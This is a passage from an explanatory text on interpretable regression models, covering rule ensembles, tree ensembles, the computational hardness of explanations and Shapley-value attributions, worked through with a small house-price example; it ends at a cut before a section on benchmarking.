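Cubist has two options that improve accuracy further. The first is committees, which are model trees built one after another. If the first tree predicts too high a price for a house, the program lowers that house's price in the data for the second tree. The final prediction is the average over all the trees, so Cubist becomes an ensemble once it has a second tree. The rules also become harder to interpret, because those from the second tree describe adjusted prices, not the prices buyers paid.

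The second option corrects each prediction using the most similar training cases. *Cubist Regresion Models* applies both options to the Ames data:

| Model | Rules | R² on test houses |
|---|---|---|
| One committee | 14 | 0.820 |
| Three committees | 34 | 0.839 |
| Three committees and five neighbours | 34, plus the training data | 0.848 |

With the neighbour correction, the rules alone no longer determine the prediction, so a reader also needs the training data. In the R version, the user chooses the number of neighbours when making predictions, after building the model. The same printed rules can therefore give different prices, and a validator needs this setting along with the rules. In this example, both options together reduce the typical error from about 19% of the price to about 17%, which may not be worth the loss of readability.

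### Lists that give a mean and a spread

*Discovering outstanding subgroup lists for numeric targets using MDL* (Proença, Grünwald and colleagues, 2020) presents a list learner designed for numeric outcomes. Each rule gives the mean and standard deviation of the cases it covers, so the reader also learns how far individual cases may lie from the prediction. In the list for the eight houses, rule 2 would read "340, give or take 40".

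MDL stands for minimum description length. The idea is to choose the list that allows the shortest description of the data, measured in bits:

total length = length of the list + length of the outcomes, given the list

A new rule makes the list longer, but it shortens the description of the outcomes if the cases it covers are unusual and similar to one another. The program keeps the rule only if the combined length of the list and the description decreases, so the user doesn't need to choose the number of rules. The program builds the list step by step and may not find the best one.

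The researchers' example is about how many days in advance people book hotels. Over all 18,550 bookings, the mean is 92 days and the standard deviation is 99. One rule covers 16 bookings made through corporate channels for four weeknights in September, with a mean of 343 days and a standard deviation of 3. Describing each of these 16 bookings takes about 9 fewer bits with the rule's mean and standard deviation than with the overall ones. The rule saves roughly 140 bits in total, which is more than the number needed to write down its three conditions.

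Proença and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order makes a list slightly less interpretable. As a partial remedy, they add a column showing the share of each rule's cases that earlier rules also cover. In the hotel example, this share is 0% for the second, third and fourth rules, so each can be read alone. Any rule list could include such a column.

These lists are meant to find unusual groups, which limits their use for prediction. The last rule always gives the mean and spread of the whole data set, so the list for the eight houses would have to end in "otherwise, predict 340" instead of 260, and R² would fall from 0.84 to 0.56. Separating the far houses would take another rule. In a student thesis at Leiden, Opdam nevertheless tested the lists as regression models. A variant that describes each group with a histogram instead of a bell curve had a lower squared error on average.

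### Adding rules up

RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, introduced, is the best-known way to build a rule set whose outputs add up. It works in three steps:

1. Grow several hundred small trees by gradient boosting, each on a random part of the data.
2. Turn every branch and leaf into a rule that equals 1 if a case meets its conditions and 0 if it doesn't. A tree with four leaves yields six rules, so 333 trees of this size yield about 2,000.
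3. Use the rules as inputs to a lasso regression, which looks for the coefficients that minimise

squared error + λ × (sum of the coefficients' absolute values)

The penalty λ pushes coefficients towards zero, and typically 80% to 90% of them become exactly zero. The remaining rules form the model. Friedman and Popescu also add the original inputs, such as floor area, as ordinary linear terms, because approximating a straight line with steps can take many rules.

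For the eight houses, with "large" meaning at least 80 m², the result could be:

price = 220 + 80 × [large] + 120 × [near] + 80 × [near and large]

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A large house near the station matches all three rules and gets 220 + 80 + 120 + 80 = 500. The other three groups get 340, 300 and 220, as in the four-leaf tree.

Being near a station adds 120 for small houses and 200 for large ones, because the third rule also applies to the large ones. The last coefficient, 80, is the amount by which the premium for size is greater near the station (160) than far from it (80). It does not mean that large houses near a station cost 80 more than others.

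The coefficients are not even unique. This equation makes exactly the same predictions:

price = 300 + 40 × [near] + 160 × [near and large] − 80 × [far and small]

Now the coefficient of "near" is 40, which is not the effect of location for any house. The lasso does not favor either equation, because in both the absolute values of the coefficients add up to 280, the lowest total possible when predictions range from 220 to 500.

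Friedman and Popescu rank rules by importance, which they define as

importance = |coefficient| × √(s × (1 − s))

where s is the share of training cases that match the rule. In the first equation, "near" is the most important rule, with a score of 60. In the second it is the least important, with a score of 20. A ranking of overlapping rules can therefore depend on which of several equivalent equations the program happens to find.

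The researchers warn that a rule with two inputs does not prove that the inputs interact, because other rules may cancel the effect. They recommend analysing the equation as a whole. For example, one can set all eight houses to "near", average the predictions, and do the same with "far". Both equations give an average of 420 for "near" and 260 for "far".

RuleFit models can also be long. Friedman and Popescu tested the method on artificial data with 100 inputs, only eight of which affected the outcome. The model had 351 terms, and the six most important gave a reasonable picture of how the outcome depended on the eight inputs, but a prediction requires all 351. In the penguin example, tidymodels obtained 110 terms from ten trees, although a larger penalty would have left fewer. The rules also contained redundant conditions of the kind that Cubist removes. Fokkema (2017), in *Fitting Prediction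 Rule Ensembles with R Package pre*, tested a later version on four data sets and found that it was more accurate than the original and used fewer terms.

### Keeping the rules that recur

Rules taken from the same trees are strongly correlated, and the lasso's choice among correlated inputs is unstable. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2020) gives this as the reason RuleFit can select very different rules after a small change in the data. The paper's alternative, SIRUS, grows a random forest and keeps the rules that appear in the largest share of its trees.

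SIRUS keeps rules that recur across many trees, so different trees must be able to produce exactly the same rule. If trees could split at any value, "at least 80 m²" and "at least 81 m²" would count as two rules, and neither would appear often. SIRUS therefore allows only a few cut-offs per input, usually those that divide the data into ten equal parts. The rules it keeps have one or two conditions, since longer ones rarely recur.

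Each rule gives one value for cases that match and another for those that don't. The eight houses could have these two:

- If near, 420; otherwise 260.
- If at least 80 m², 400; otherwise 280.

SIRUS multiplies each rule's value by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. With weights of 1 and a constant of −340, the prediction for a large house near the station is 420 + 400 − 340 = 480, and R² is 0.88. SIRUS would make the weights slightly smaller, because it penalises large ones. Unlike RuleFit, it doesn't allow negative weights, so a rule that gives near houses the higher value always raises their predictions relative to far ones.

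The size of an effect is still hard to see. The researchers' model of ozone levels in Los Angeles has 11 rules, and the first gives 7 below 65°F and 19 otherwise. On a day when every rule gives the higher of its two values, the prediction is 22.7. If the temperature were 60°F and everything else stayed the same, four rules would switch to their lower values and the prediction would fall by about 9, to 13.4, even though the first rule's two values differ by 12.

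To measure stability, Bénard and colleagues compare the rules from two runs on different data:

stability = 2 × (number of shared rules) / (total number of rules in both runs)

If one run gives 10 rules, another gives 12, and they have 8 in common, stability is (2 × 8)/(10 + 12), or 0.73. The table shows results for five of the eight data sets. Unexplained variance is another name for relative error, so lower is better.

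| Data set | Rules: RuleFit | Rules: SIRUS | Stability: RuleFit | Stability: SIRUS | Unexplained variance: RuleFit | Unexplained variance: SIRUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 12 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Processor performance | 44 | 9 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Ozone | 21 | 11 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| House prices | 54 | 6 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Abalone | 58 | 8 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.66 |

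SIRUS was much more stable on all eight data sets, even though the researchers helped RuleFit by restricting its cut-offs in the same way for this comparison. They describe SIRUS as comparable in accuracy to its competitors. This is fair for diabetes, where it nearly matches a random forest, but not for house prices or abalone, where even a single CART tree left less variance unexplained (0.28 and 0.56). With about 50 rules, SIRUS's unexplained variance for house prices fell to 0.20, but its stability dropped to around 0.5.

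The stability scores probably also overstate how consistent the rules would be on new data, because they come from ten-fold cross-validation, in which any two training sets share eight ninths of their cases. Bénard and colleagues prove that stability approaches 1 as the data set grows, even for independent samples, but the proof doesn't show how stable the rules would be with 500 cases.

### Conditions that are weighted sums

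Most rules compare one input at a time with a cut-off. An oblique rule compares a weighted sum of several inputs with a cut-off, as in "area − 20 × distance is at least 55". It is called oblique because the boundary of this condition is a slanted line on a chart of area against distance, rather than the horizontal or vertical line of an ordinary condition.

Only the three most expensive of the eight houses meet this condition. Predicting 460 for them and 268 for the rest gives an R² of 0.76, whereas the best ordinary condition gives 0.56. However, "near and at least 60 m²" picks out the same three houses and is much easier to check.

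*Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns such rules one at a time. For each new rule, the method looks for a weighted sum that separates cases where the current predictions are too low from cases where they are too high. It then recalculates the coefficients of all the rules. In the experiments, a rule could use at most five inputs, counting repeats.

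The researchers measure a model's complexity by adding up its rules, conditions and the inputs in each condition. They then ask how complex a model must be to cut the squared error to half that of a constant prediction. The table gives the median complexity needed for the five regression data sets on which both methods reached this target.

| Data set | Ordinary rules | Oblique rules |
|---|---|---|
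| California house prices | 38 | 20 |
| Car prices | 10 | 6 |
| Artificial data 1 | 26 | 13 |
| Artificial data 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Artificial data 3 | 14 | 13 |

For California, one model with ordinary rules has five rules and 14 conditions, while its oblique counterpart has only two rules and three conditions. The first of the two applies if

0.52 × income + 0.01 × house age + 0.27 × bedrooms − latitude − 0.98 × longitude ≥ 84.02

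Few people could check this in their heads, but the latitude and longitude terms roughly measure closeness to the coast. Together they contribute 82.2 in San Francisco and 80.5 in Sacramento, which is farther inland. The coast runs diagonally across the map, so it is difficult to describe with separate limits on latitude and longitude.

The experiments don't show whether fewer but more complicated conditions are easier to read, because no people took part. The complexity measure also favours oblique rules. It gives "area − 20 × distance is at least 55" a score of 4 (one rule, one condition, two inputs) and "near and at least 60 m²" a score of 5. Behzadimanesh and colleagues say that the measure mainly reflects the memory needed to store a model, and that weighted sums probably take considerably more mental effort. They suggest limiting the weights to small whole numbers.

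An oblique condition is probably easiest to read when its weighted sum matches a quantity that has a name. The researchers show that a weighted sum of logarithms can express a ratio, and in a diabetes model their program found a condition resembling the body mass index, which a doctor would understand immediately. But once someone recognises such a quantity, it is simpler to calculate it beforehand and use it as an input to ordinary rules, as one could also do with distance to the coast.

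### What a reader must do to get one prediction

In a tree, a reader follows one path and reads off a number or calculates one equation. The table compares the other forms.

| Form | Steps for one prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list with constants | Check the rules from the top, stop at the first match and read off the number | Eight houses: 3 rules |
| Rule list with equations (M5Rules) | Do the same, then calculate one equation | Bolts: 3 rules |
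| Cubist, one committee | Check every rule, calculate the equation of each match and average the results | Ames: 14 rules |
| Cubist with committees and neighbours | Do the same for each committee, average again, then find similar training cases and correct the result | Ames: 34 rules and 2,344 training houses |
| RuleFit | Check every rule, add the coefficients of those that apply, then add the constant and the linear terms | Artificial data: 351 terms |
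| SIRUS | For every rule, choose one of two values and multiply it by the weight, then add everything up with the constant | Ozone: 11 rules |
| Oblique rules | Calculate a weighted sum for every condition, then add the constant and the coefficients of the rules that apply | California: 2 rules with 3 weighted sums |

A short list takes the least work to read, but additive rules make it easier to work out how a change would affect the prediction. If an owner extends a house from 70 to 90 m², only the rules that mention floor area can start or stop applying, and the reader can add up the differences. In a list, the extended house may match an earlier rule or drop to a later one, so the reader has to start again from the top.

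## Why are ensembles hard to read, and what do feature attributions recover?

RuleFit and SIRUS both grow hundreds of trees and keep only a small part of them. Random forests and gradient boosting keep all their trees, so no single path through a tree explains a prediction.

### Random forests

The trees in a forest need to differ from one another, so the program adds randomness in two ways. It grows each tree on its own resample of the data. With eight houses, it draws a house at random eight times, with repeats allowed, so each house has a 34% chance of being left out of a given tree's data ((7/8)⁸ = 0.34). At every question, the program also considers only a random selection of the inputs, which stops a strong input such as distance from coming first in every tree. *Optimization of Tree Ensembles* (Mišić, 2017) traces the resampling to a 1996 paper by Breiman, who called it bagging. Breiman's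 random forest of 2001 added the random selection of inputs.

Averaging helps because single trees are unstable. The variance of a prediction measures this instability: it is the average squared distance from the prediction's own mean over many possible training sets. If each tree's prediction has variance σ² and any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of B trees has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / B

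Suppose a single tree's prediction for some house typically varies by 60 (σ = 60). The average of 100 trees varies by only 6 if the trees are uncorrelated, but by 27 if their correlation is 0.2 and by 43 if it is 0.5. More trees would barely help in the last two cases, because adding trees doesn't reduce the variation that the trees share. The program therefore makes the trees different by limiting their choice of inputs, even though this makes each tree slightly worse.

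Averaging doesn't remove errors that the trees share, such as predicting too low a price for the most expensive house. Because averaging reduces the instability of individual trees, the program can leave them unpruned, so they are often much deeper than a tree meant for people to read.

### Gradient boosting

Gradient boosting starts from the mean and adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors that remain. For the eight houses, the first prediction is 340 for every house. The best one-question tree for the errors splits the houses by distance, adding 80 for near houses and subtracting 80 for far ones. The best tree for the remaining errors splits them by area, adding 60 from 80 m² upwards and subtracting 60 below.

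| House | Price | Error of the mean | Error after the first tree | Error after the second tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, 50 m² | 300 | −40 | −120 | −60 |
| Near, 70 m² | 380 | 40 | −40 | 20 |
| Near, 90 m² | 460 | 120 | 40 | −20 |
| Near, 110 m² | 540 | 200 | 120 | 60 |
| Far, 50 m² | 200 | −140 | −60 | 0 |
| Far, 70 m² | 240 | −100 | −20 | 40 |
| Far, 90 m² | 280 | −60 | 20 | −40 |
| Far, 110 m² | 320 | −20 | 60 | 0 |

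The squared errors fall from 91,200 to 40,000 and then to 11,200, so R² is 0.88. This ensemble is easy to read because the predicted price is 340, plus or minus 80 depending on distance and plus or minus 60 depending on area.

Adding more one-question trees would keep the model readable, because their sum is always one curve for distance plus one curve for area. But its R² on these houses could never exceed 0.96, which the linear equation from the first section also reaches. Neither model can represent that an extra square metre is worth more near the station. Trees with two or more questions in a row can, and most boosted models use them.

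Real programs also multiply each tree's output by a small factor, such as 0.1, so that no single tree has much influence. The first tree for the eight houses would then add or subtract only 8, and the first three trees would split on distance before area became the better split. The factor may increase the number of trees a model needs from two to dozens.

### How the regions multiply

Two trees with four leaves each can divide houses into up to 16 groups, since a house can fall into any leaf of the first tree and any leaf of the second. Three such trees allow up to 64 combinations, and ten allow about a million. In general, k trees with m leaves each allow up to mᵏ combinations, although many are impossible, such as "under 60 m²" in one tree and "over 80 m²" in another.

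The number of cut-offs also limits how readable an ensemble is. Nine cut-offs divide an input into ten ranges, so with ten inputs, 90different questions can produce up to 10¹⁰ cells, each of which can have its own prediction. Reading these predictions at one per second would take more than 300 years.

Whether the cells are a problem depends on how the trees combine the questions. If each of the 90 questions has its own tree, ten curves with ten steps each, or 100 numbers, describe the model completely. If the trees mix inputs, the effect of one input can change from cell to cell, and the curves are no longer enough. The boosted model of household income from the first section had up to 32,000 leaves, and a reader couldn't tell from a list of them which 500 go together.

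### What a program can find out about an ensemble

A program can search the regions for the reader, but some searches may take far too long. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied how the computation needed for five kinds of explanation grows with the size of the model. The four-leaf tree can illustrate two of the ideas they use. For large and small houses, it predicts 500 and 340 near the station and 300 and 220 farther out. Suppose a lender asks whether a house is worth more than 350.

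A sufficient reason is a set of input values that determines the answer, whatever the other inputs are. For a small, far house the answer is no, and either fact alone is a sufficient reason, because no small house and no far house gets more than 350. For a large, near house the answer is yes, and the two facts are sufficient only together.

A minimum change is the smallest set of inputs that could reverse the answer if changed. The small, far house would need a change in both inputs, while a change in either input would be enough for the large, near house.

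The table compares a single tree with an ensemble whose trees vote on a yes-or-no answer.

| Task | One tree | Voting ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether given inputs are a sufficient reason | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Find a minimum change | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count how many cases keep the same answer when some inputs stay fixed | Polynomial time | #P-complete |
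| Compute Shapley values (explained below) | Polynomial time | #P-hard |

Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, such as its square. For an NP-complete problem, a program can quickly check a proposed solution, but no known method always finds one in polynomial time. For a coNP-complete problem, a program can quickly check a counterexample. #P problems involve counting all the solutions, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably stay hard even for a machine that could solve NP problems instantly. Most computer scientists believe that none of the hard problems in the table can be solved in polynomial time.

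The proof builds logical formulas out of trees. For a formula that is true if at least one of three conditions holds, Bassan and colleagues turn each condition into a tree that votes yes when the condition holds, then add two trees that always vote yes. A majority of the five votes then needs only one more yes, so the ensemble votes yes exactly when the formula is true. Checking whether the ensemble's answer can ever change therefore amounts to checking whether the formula can ever be false, a classic hard problem.

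The construction also suggests why keeping the trees small does not help. A condition with three parts needs a tree with only four leaves, and a long formula needs many of these small trees. Bassan and colleagues report that all five tasks remain hard for ensembles even when each tree's size has a fixed limit.

Limiting the number of trees does help. A program can go through every combination of leaves, and for k trees with m leaves each, the number of combinations is mᵏ, which is polynomial in m when k is fixed. Five trees with 64 leaves each have about a billion combinations, which a computer can handle, while 500 trees with four leaves each have about 10³⁰¹. Four of the five tasks are therefore tractable for a small number of trees, but finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for one tree. A program can still find a sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped, though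 a smaller one may exist. The researchers conclude that a few deep trees are preferable to many shallow ones. This advice is about computing time, and a person reading the trees may well prefer the shallow ones.

These results concern the worst case. A hardness proof means that some ensembles are too hard for every known method, but typical ensembles may be much easier. It is also weak evidence of how easily people can read a model. A tree with 10,000 leaves falls in the table's easy column, though a person would struggle to read it.

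### Does the hardness carry over to regression?

The proofs are for classifiers, but they also cover ensembles that average numbers and compare the result with a limit, as the lender does with 350. For predictions that aren't compared with a limit, an appendix to the paper redefines a sufficient reason as a set of inputs that keeps the prediction within a chosen tolerance. The appendix suggests that the other definitions can be adapted similarly, but it does not prove each result again, and it warns that the results for Shapley values may differ.

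There is independent evidence that sufficient reasons are hard to compute for regression too. If no inputs are fixed, checking the tolerance means finding the ensemble's highest and lowest predictions. A single tree's highest prediction is its highest leaf, but a sum of trees may not be able to reach all of its trees' highest leaves at once, because one may require a house near the station and another a house far away. Mišić proved that finding the inputs that maximise a weighted sum of trees is NP-hard.

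The same paper shows that the problem can be easier in practice than in the worst case. Mišić's method solved small and medium-sized problems exactly within minutes. For a drug design task with thousands of inputs, it found the best or nearly the best compound within two hours. A validator who wants to know whether a pricing model's output can ever exceed a certain amount may therefore get an answer, but isn't guaranteed one.

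A sufficient reason has to hold for every conceivable case, including cases that never occur, so it often contains nearly all the inputs. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study a looser version in which the answer only has to stay the same with, say, 95% probability. For a fixed data set, they give a polynomial-time method for finding a set of inputs that meets this standard on average over all the cases, and from which no input can be dropped. The method works for any classifier, including tree ensembles. Doing the same for one particular case, such as a single house, remains NP-hard.

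### Shapley values

Feature attribution divides a model's prediction among its inputs instead of looking for the reasons behind it. The most popular method is based on Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP.

The method starts from the average prediction and reveals the inputs one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in the prediction when it is revealed. Since the change can depend on what is already known, the method averages over all possible orders. As a formula,

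φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where φᵢ is the credit for input i, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

For the large house near the station, the four-leaf tree predicts 500. The average prediction is 340 if nothing is known, 420 if only "near" is known and 400 if only "large" is known.

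| Order | Credit for distance | Credit for area |
|---|---|---|
| Distance first | 420 − 340 = 80 | 500 − 420 = 80 |
| Area first | 500 − 400 = 100 | 400 − 340 = 60 |
| Average | 90 | 70 |

The explanation is thus 340 + 90 + 70 = 500. This sum doesn't show that area makes a bigger difference near the station (160) than farther out (80).

The attributions for all four groups show more:

| House | Prediction | Distance | Area |
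|---|---|---|---|
| Near, large | 500 | +90 | +70 |
| Near, small | 340 | +70 | −70 |
| Far, large | 300 | −90 | +50 |
| Far, small | 220 | −70 | −50 |

The credit for area is 140 higher for large houses than for small ones near the station, and 100 higher farther out. The difference between the two locations is now visible, but smaller than in the tree itself, because half of the joint effect of distance and area is credited to distance.

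*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) proposes reporting joint effects separately. For the large, near house, distance then gets 80, area gets 60 and their interaction gets 20. Every prediction of the tree is 340 ± 80 ± 60 ± 20, which is the boosted model from above plus an interaction term. This is a complete description when there are two inputs, but with 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs to report, and effects that involve three inputs at once are still divided among them.

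### Why sums of trees are easy to attribute

Each v(S) is an average prediction, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The attributions for a sum of trees are therefore the sums of the attributions for each tree. In the boosted model with two trees, the first tree attributes 80 to distance for the large, near house, and the second attributes 60 to area. Together they explain the prediction of 480. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) writes out the same argument for a random forest, whose attributions are the averages of its trees' attributions. A program can therefore compute attributions for 1,000 trees one tree at a time, without examining combinations of leaves from different trees.

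This shortcut fails for majority votes, because the result depends on which trees vote yes together, and that can't be determined from each tree's average vote. Regression ensembles can use the shortcut, so they avoid the hardness in the last row of the earlier table.

The number of sets S is still a problem, because it doubles with every input and exceeds 10³⁰ for 100 inputs. TreeSHAP, introduced by Lundberg and colleagues, processes all the sets at once. Each set follows the branch that fits the case when a question is about a known input, and otherwise follows both branches, weighted by the share of training cases in each. TreeSHAP tracks the proportion of sets of each size that reaches each leaf. For T trees with up to L leaves, M inputs and a depth of D questions, this reduces the running time from the order of T × L × 2ᴹ to the order of T × L × D². Lundberg and colleagues explained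 a prediction from 1,000 trees with a depth of 10 and 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) later reduced the D² to D.

Speed also depends on how "unknown" is defined. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares three definitions. The table gives the results when the averages come from a finite data set.

| Definition | What stands in for the unknown inputs | Regression ensemble | Voting ensemble |
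|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The values of one reference case | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Interventional | Values from the data, regardless of the known inputs | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Conditional | Values from cases that match the known inputs | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Conditional values are hard to compute even for a single tree. Lundberg and colleagues presented TreeSHAP as an exact method for them, but Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues gave a counterexample in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) and proved that no small correction could make the claim true. The path-dependent version described above only approximates conditional values, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes it as biased. A second version of TreeSHAP computes interventional values exactly, so a firm that reports "SHAP values" should say which version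 it used.

### The choice of comparison

An attribution explains why a prediction differs from an average, so it depends on whose average it is. Here are three interventional explanations of the same prediction of 500:

| Compared with | Average prediction | Distance | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight houses | 340 | +90 | +70 |
| The near houses | 420 | 0 | +80 |
| The far houses | 260 | +180 | +60 |

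All three are correct. A surveyor would probably compare the house with others near the station, and so would learn nothing about the value of the location. To save time, programs often draw a random sample of cases for the comparison. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that repeated runs with different samples can give different explanations for the same prediction. Fixing the sample and reporting it easily avoids this problem, but someone still has to choose the comparison group.

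Correlated inputs are harder to handle. The four near houses, for example, have 2, 3, 4 and 5 rooms in order of size. Three equations from the section on model trees predict their prices perfectly. The table shows the attributions for the house with 110 m² and 5 rooms, compared with the average of 420.

| Equation | Interventional: area | Interventional: rooms | Conditional: area | Conditional: rooms |
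|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 + 4 × area | +120 | 0 | +60 | +60 |
| 120 + 2 × area + 40 × rooms | +60 | +60 | +60 | +60 |
| 80 + 6 × area − 40 × rooms | +180 | −60 | +60 | +60 |

The interventional values describe the equation, but computing them means pricing houses that don't exist, such as one with 50 m² and 5 rooms. The conditional values use only real houses, but they give rooms a credit of 60 even in the first equation, which doesn't use rooms. A developer debugging the equation needs the interventional values, while the conditional values better show what can be learned about the price from the two facts.

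The literature treats this as a general weakness. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, lists sensitivity to correlated inputs among the main limitations of Shapley values and says that the definition of v substantially affects the results. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the two versions of TreeSHAP disagree whenever inputs are correlated. Inputs are nearly always correlated in data on houses, people or companies.

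### Disagreement and manipulation

Other attribution methods can give different answers. An older method for trees, named after Saabas, follows the case down the tree and credits the feature in each question with the resulting change in the average. For the large, near house, it gives distance 80 and area 80. If the tree's first question were about area and the four leaves stayed the same, it would give distance 100 and area 60. TreeSHAP gives distance 90 and area 70 for both trees.

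Lundberg and colleagues found a worse fault in the Saabas method, which can give an input less credit even when the input matters more. One of their trees predicts a disease risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. A second tree makes the same predictions but adds 10 for every patient with a cough, so cough matters more. The second tree splits on cough first instead of fever, and for a patient with both symptoms the Saabas credit for cough drops from 40 to 25, while its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35. Two common measures of an input's overall importance, which count how often trees split on it or how much error those splits remove, also rank fever above cough in the second tree.

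When attribution methods disagree, one is sometimes clearly better, but in many cases none is. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which different methods gave widely different results, and others in which a model's provider manipulated the explanations.

The three equations show how a firm can manipulate feature attributions. If it wants to hide how its model uses rooms, it can pick the first equation, which gives rooms an interventional value of 0 but leaves the price of every real house near the station unchanged. Günther and colleagues prove more generally that when two inputs always move together, a developer can get the desired SHAP values by changing the model only for combinations that never occur, which leaves every real prediction unchanged.

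Perfect correlation is rare, so real manipulation would usually leave traces. An auditor who has access to the model, and not only to the explanations, can also test unusual combinations directly. For example, the three equations give 300, 420 and 180 for a near house with 50 m² and 5 rooms.

### Credit is not advice

People who get an explanation often want to know what they could change, but attributions don't show this. The large house near the station may have 90 m². Its area gets a credit of +70, but extending it to 110 m² would leave the tree's prediction at 500. In the comparison with other near houses, distance gets 0, but the tree would predict 200 less for the same house 3 km from the station.

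Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such cases can arise with any method that meets two conditions. The attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and in a model without interactions each input must get the credit it would get on its own. SHAP meets both. If the class of possible models is rich enough, users of such a method can't in general do better than random guessing at whether raising an input would raise or lower the prediction. The researchers also found failures in experiments on eight data sets.

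Their example of a risky inference is a study of clinical trials that inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. In general, values near zero don't imply this.

The theorem assumes models whose predictions can vary freely near the case being explained, as those of neural networks can. Trees with a few large leaves are less flexible, so the result may be too pessimistic for them. Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend changing the input and running the model again to see how the prediction changes, which works for any model. For an owner planning one extension, this takes one extra prediction.

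*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that, for some models, no attribution method can both point people in a useful direction and change only gradually from one person to the next. Suppose a model gives applicants a good result when some input is low or high, but not when it is in the middle. Just below the middle, useful advice is to lower the input, and just above it, to raise it. The advice has to flip at some point, so two nearly identical applicants get opposite explanations.

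### What defenders reply

The main argument for Shapley values is that they are the only attributions with three desirable properties, which Lundberg and colleagues name: the attributions add up to the prediction, unknown inputs get no credit, and an input never loses credit when the model changes so that the input has more effect. The Saabas method fails the third. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives a full proof of uniqueness. Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 people to divide the risk in the first fever-and-cough tree between the symptoms, and the most popular answer was the equal split that SHAP gives. This is weak support because the two symptoms play the same role in that tree, so almost any fair method would split the credit equally.

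Shapley values are unique only once v is defined. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts the critics' case against the usual definition, which it calls critically flawed, but keeps Shapley values and replaces v with a function based on logic. For example, v could be 1 if the known inputs are a sufficient reason and 0 if they aren't. In the earlier example of a lender with a limit of 320, every near house passes, whatever its size. For the small house near the station, ordinary Shapley values give distance +70 and area −70, as if they mattered equally. Under the new definition, distance gets all the credit. However, a program now has to check sufficient reasons, which is hard for ensembles, so the method loses the speed that made TreeSHAP popular.

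A second reply to critics is that the computation is more dependable than they suggest, at least for regression. Marzouk and colleagues prove that baseline and interventional SHAP values for regression ensembles can be computed in polynomial time, even when the averages come from certain statistical models of the data rather than a finite list of cases. These models can include correlations between inputs. The result counters the complaint that SHAP values are only rough estimates, but it doesn't help with choosing a comparison or giving advice.

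Günther and colleagues, in a revision dated November 2026, find that an exact attribution only sometimes tells the reader anything new. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some model behaviour that the prediction alone leaves open. SHAP fails this test for trees of unlimited depth. The attributions for a house of 87 m² at 1.3 km depend only on the average prediction and on the predictions for houses that share its exact area or its exact distance. A deep enough tree can put a tiny leaf around any house that shares neither and give it any price without affecting the explanation.

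SHAP becomes informative if the tree's depth is limited, because the tree can then have only so many leaves. Boosted trees are usually shallow, but a sum of 500 trees of depth 6 is equivalent to a single tree up to 3,000 questions deep, so this guarantee probably means little for a large ensemble. Günther and colleagues suggest adding information about how stable the model is around the case, which can make an explanation informative again. They also accept that their results matter less when developers use attributions to explore data or find bugs, since a developer can test a misleading hint. Someone who receives an explanation of a decision usually can't, and a later section covers what the law requires for them.

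Attributions work best for models without interactions, where the interventional value of an input is exactly the height of its curve minus the curve's average, as with ±80 and ±60 in the boosted model with two trees. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) are boosted models deliberately restricted to a sum of curves for single inputs, sometimes with terms for a few pairs of inputs. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that if each input has a fixed list of possible values, computing exact Shapley values takes polynomial time for a regression model made of such curves, but is #P-complete for a classifier that outputs only whether the sum passes a limit. For the regression model, a developer can also plot the curves, which contain all the information in the attributions for any house.

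## How much accuracy does an interpretable model give up?

For the eight houses, the answer is little or nothing. The four-leaf tree has an R² of 0.91. An EBM can reach 0.96 with one curve for distance and one for area, or 1 if it also has a term for the pair. Symbolic regression could find this formula, which gives all eight prices exactly:

price = 100 + area × (4.4 − 0.8 × distance)

A reader can also see where the formula gives wrong predictions. At 5.5 km from the station, an extra square metre adds nothing to the predicted price, and farther out the formula predicts lower prices for larger houses than for smaller ones.

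Real data have more inputs and more noise. Researchers measure the loss of accuracy on such data by fitting many methods to the same data sets and comparing their errors on test cases.

### Nine interpretable methods on 137 data sets

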